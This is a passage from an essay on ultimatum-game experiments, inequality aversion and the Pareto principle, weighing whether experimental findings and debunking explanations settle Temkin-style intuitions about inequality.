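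The model goes wrong when we apply it outside the laboratory. Because it counts absolute gaps, it predicts that anyone with an α above 0.5 would oppose even a doubling of everyone's consumption if they were in the poorest position. That is hard to believe of 40 per cent of people. The model also gives equal weight to every gap between a person and someone better off, which Fisman and colleagues' results contradict. *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior* (2026) criticises a related model by the economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson on the grounds that different psychological processes may lie behind proposers' and responders' behaviour.

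A more basic problem is that responders care about how the split was chosen. In 1995 the psychologist Sally Blount asked responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. The average answer was $2.91 if the other player had chosen the split, but $1.20 if a random device had chosen it, although the other player still received the rest. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people also accept low offers more often from a computer than from a person. Blount's comparison is the better test, because a computer can't benefit from money, so a low offer from one doesn't leave anyone else better off than the responder.

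Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) kept a human proposer but varied the offers that person could make. In each version, the proposer could keep 8 and offer the responder 2.

| Proposer's only other option | Responders who rejected 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same rejection rate in every row, since accepting always leads to the same result. But responders were more than twice as likely to reject the split when the proposer could have offered an equal one as when the proposer had no choice. When the proposer had no choice, 18 per cent still rejected it, and some of them probably objected to the unequal result itself.

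Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that people sometimes reject an unfair offer even when refusing increases inequality. In their version of the game, the proposer kept the larger share whatever the responder did, and a responder who refused got nothing. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. A wish for equal results would have led them to accept, so they may have refused out of pride or anger.

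These experiments are therefore better evidence about unfair treatment than about unequal results. If the richest of the four people got rich from oil that happened to lie under their land, the change resembles the split chosen by a random device. If they got rich because a cousin who was a minister gave them the drilling rights, it resembles an offer of 2 from someone who could have offered 5. We should expect much more resistance to the second change, even if the consumption figures are identical.

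### Is the intuition a mistake?

Some people still feel, after thinking about it, that the four-person change is worse overall. Critics have offered several explanations of this intuition that, if correct, would mean it is unreliable.

One explanation is that we treat units of well-being like money. In *Intuitions about Declining Marginal Utility* (2001), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Baron asked people to rate how good outcomes would be for a person, and then to judge distributions of those ratings. People gave less weight to an extra point for someone who already had a high rating, just as they would to an extra dollar for someone rich. Greene and Baron consider this incoherent, because the ratings should already reflect that money matters less to the rich.

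This may undermine some intuitions in favour of prioritarianism, but it can't explain why anyone would reject a gain for all. If we wrongly discount the richest person's 80 units, we will still think they add a little. A different version of the mistake would explain the rejection better. When we read that one person is at 120 and another at 11, we may picture a mansion beside a shack and imagine the resulting envy or domination, even though the numbers are supposed to include all such effects already. We can test whether we are doing this by imagining the two people on opposite sides of Parfit's Divided World, where neither has heard of the other. If the change then seems harmless, the imagined effects were probably what bothered us.

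Another possible explanation is that people wrongly assume one person's gain must be another's loss. Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil (2022) found that people often deny that both sides benefit from ordinary purchases, and tend to think the buyer ends up worse off. Sahil Chinoy and colleagues, who surveyed about 20,000 Americans, found that those who see the world in zero-sum terms are more likely to favour redistribution. This may well explain some hostility to real growth, but it explains the experiments poorly, because subjects could see everyone's payment. A random draw also wouldn't have won over so many voters if they had thought the winner's money came from someone else. And zero-sum thinking is correct about political influence, because shares of it always add up to 100 per cent.

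The best-supported explanation is that people silently compare the change with a fairer split. Falk and his colleagues showed that making an equal division available raises rejections from 18 to 44 per cent. People also fill in missing facts about who deserves or needs what. *Mr. Fairmind is Post-Welfarist*, by Schokkaert, describes a study in which Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked students to divide grapefruit and avocados between two people. The division that gave both people the same benefit was chosen by 82 per cent of students when the fruit met a medical need, but by only 28 per cent when it suited the two people's tastes, although the two problems were mathematically identical. Someone who sees only the figures 11, 24, 45 and 120 has to guess how they came about, and may guess that the richest person took more than a fair share.

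But explaining an intuition doesn't by itself refute it, since every belief has some cause. If I think it is raining because I can see wet umbrellas, the explanation supports my belief. An explanation undermines a belief only if the cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Misreading the units and assuming a loss that didn't happen are both causes of this kind. Comparing the change with a fairer split is not a mistake, since the fairer split may be a good reason to object to how people shared the gains, but it doesn't show whether the change is worse than no change.

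Even a successful explanation of this kind would only remove one reason for believing that the change is worse. Temkin doesn't rely on a quick reaction to a list of numbers, and his case of the saints and sinners would need a separate reply. We also can't learn why a particular philosopher believes something from studies of what most people think. Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questions whether the health care surveys that Otsuka and Voorhoeve start from support their argument against prioritarianism, and moving from surveys to moral theory is no easier here.

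### Can we explain away the Pareto principle too?

The intuition that a gain for all must be an improvement also comes partly from the same confusion between money and well-being. Feldstein's readers see that nobody has lost money and may conclude too quickly that nobody is worse off.

Self-interest may also play a part. Traub's students favored Pareto improvements most reliably when only their own payment was at stake, and Beckman's subjects did so when any of the gains might turn out to be theirs. Choosing more money for yourself is sensible, but it doesn't show that you judge the society to be better.

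Training is another possible cause. Most of Traub's subjects were studying economics, business or industrial engineering, and the experiment took place in an introductory economics course. The publisher of Amiel and Cowell's book wonders whether economists' concept of inequality survives through "serial brainwashing" in their teaching. Students who have spent a term treating every move up and to the right on a graph as an improvement may judge a table of incomes the same way.

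As before, we can correct for these influences by supposing that the numbers measure well-being, we have no stake in the outcome, and no other division was possible. Most people would probably still find it hard to say what is bad about the change, because there is no one for whom it is bad. This reasoning depends on the idea that anything that makes an outcome worse must be worse for someone, not on misreading the numbers or hoping for a share of the gains. Temkin denies that idea, and counting how many people accept it won't settle whether he is right.
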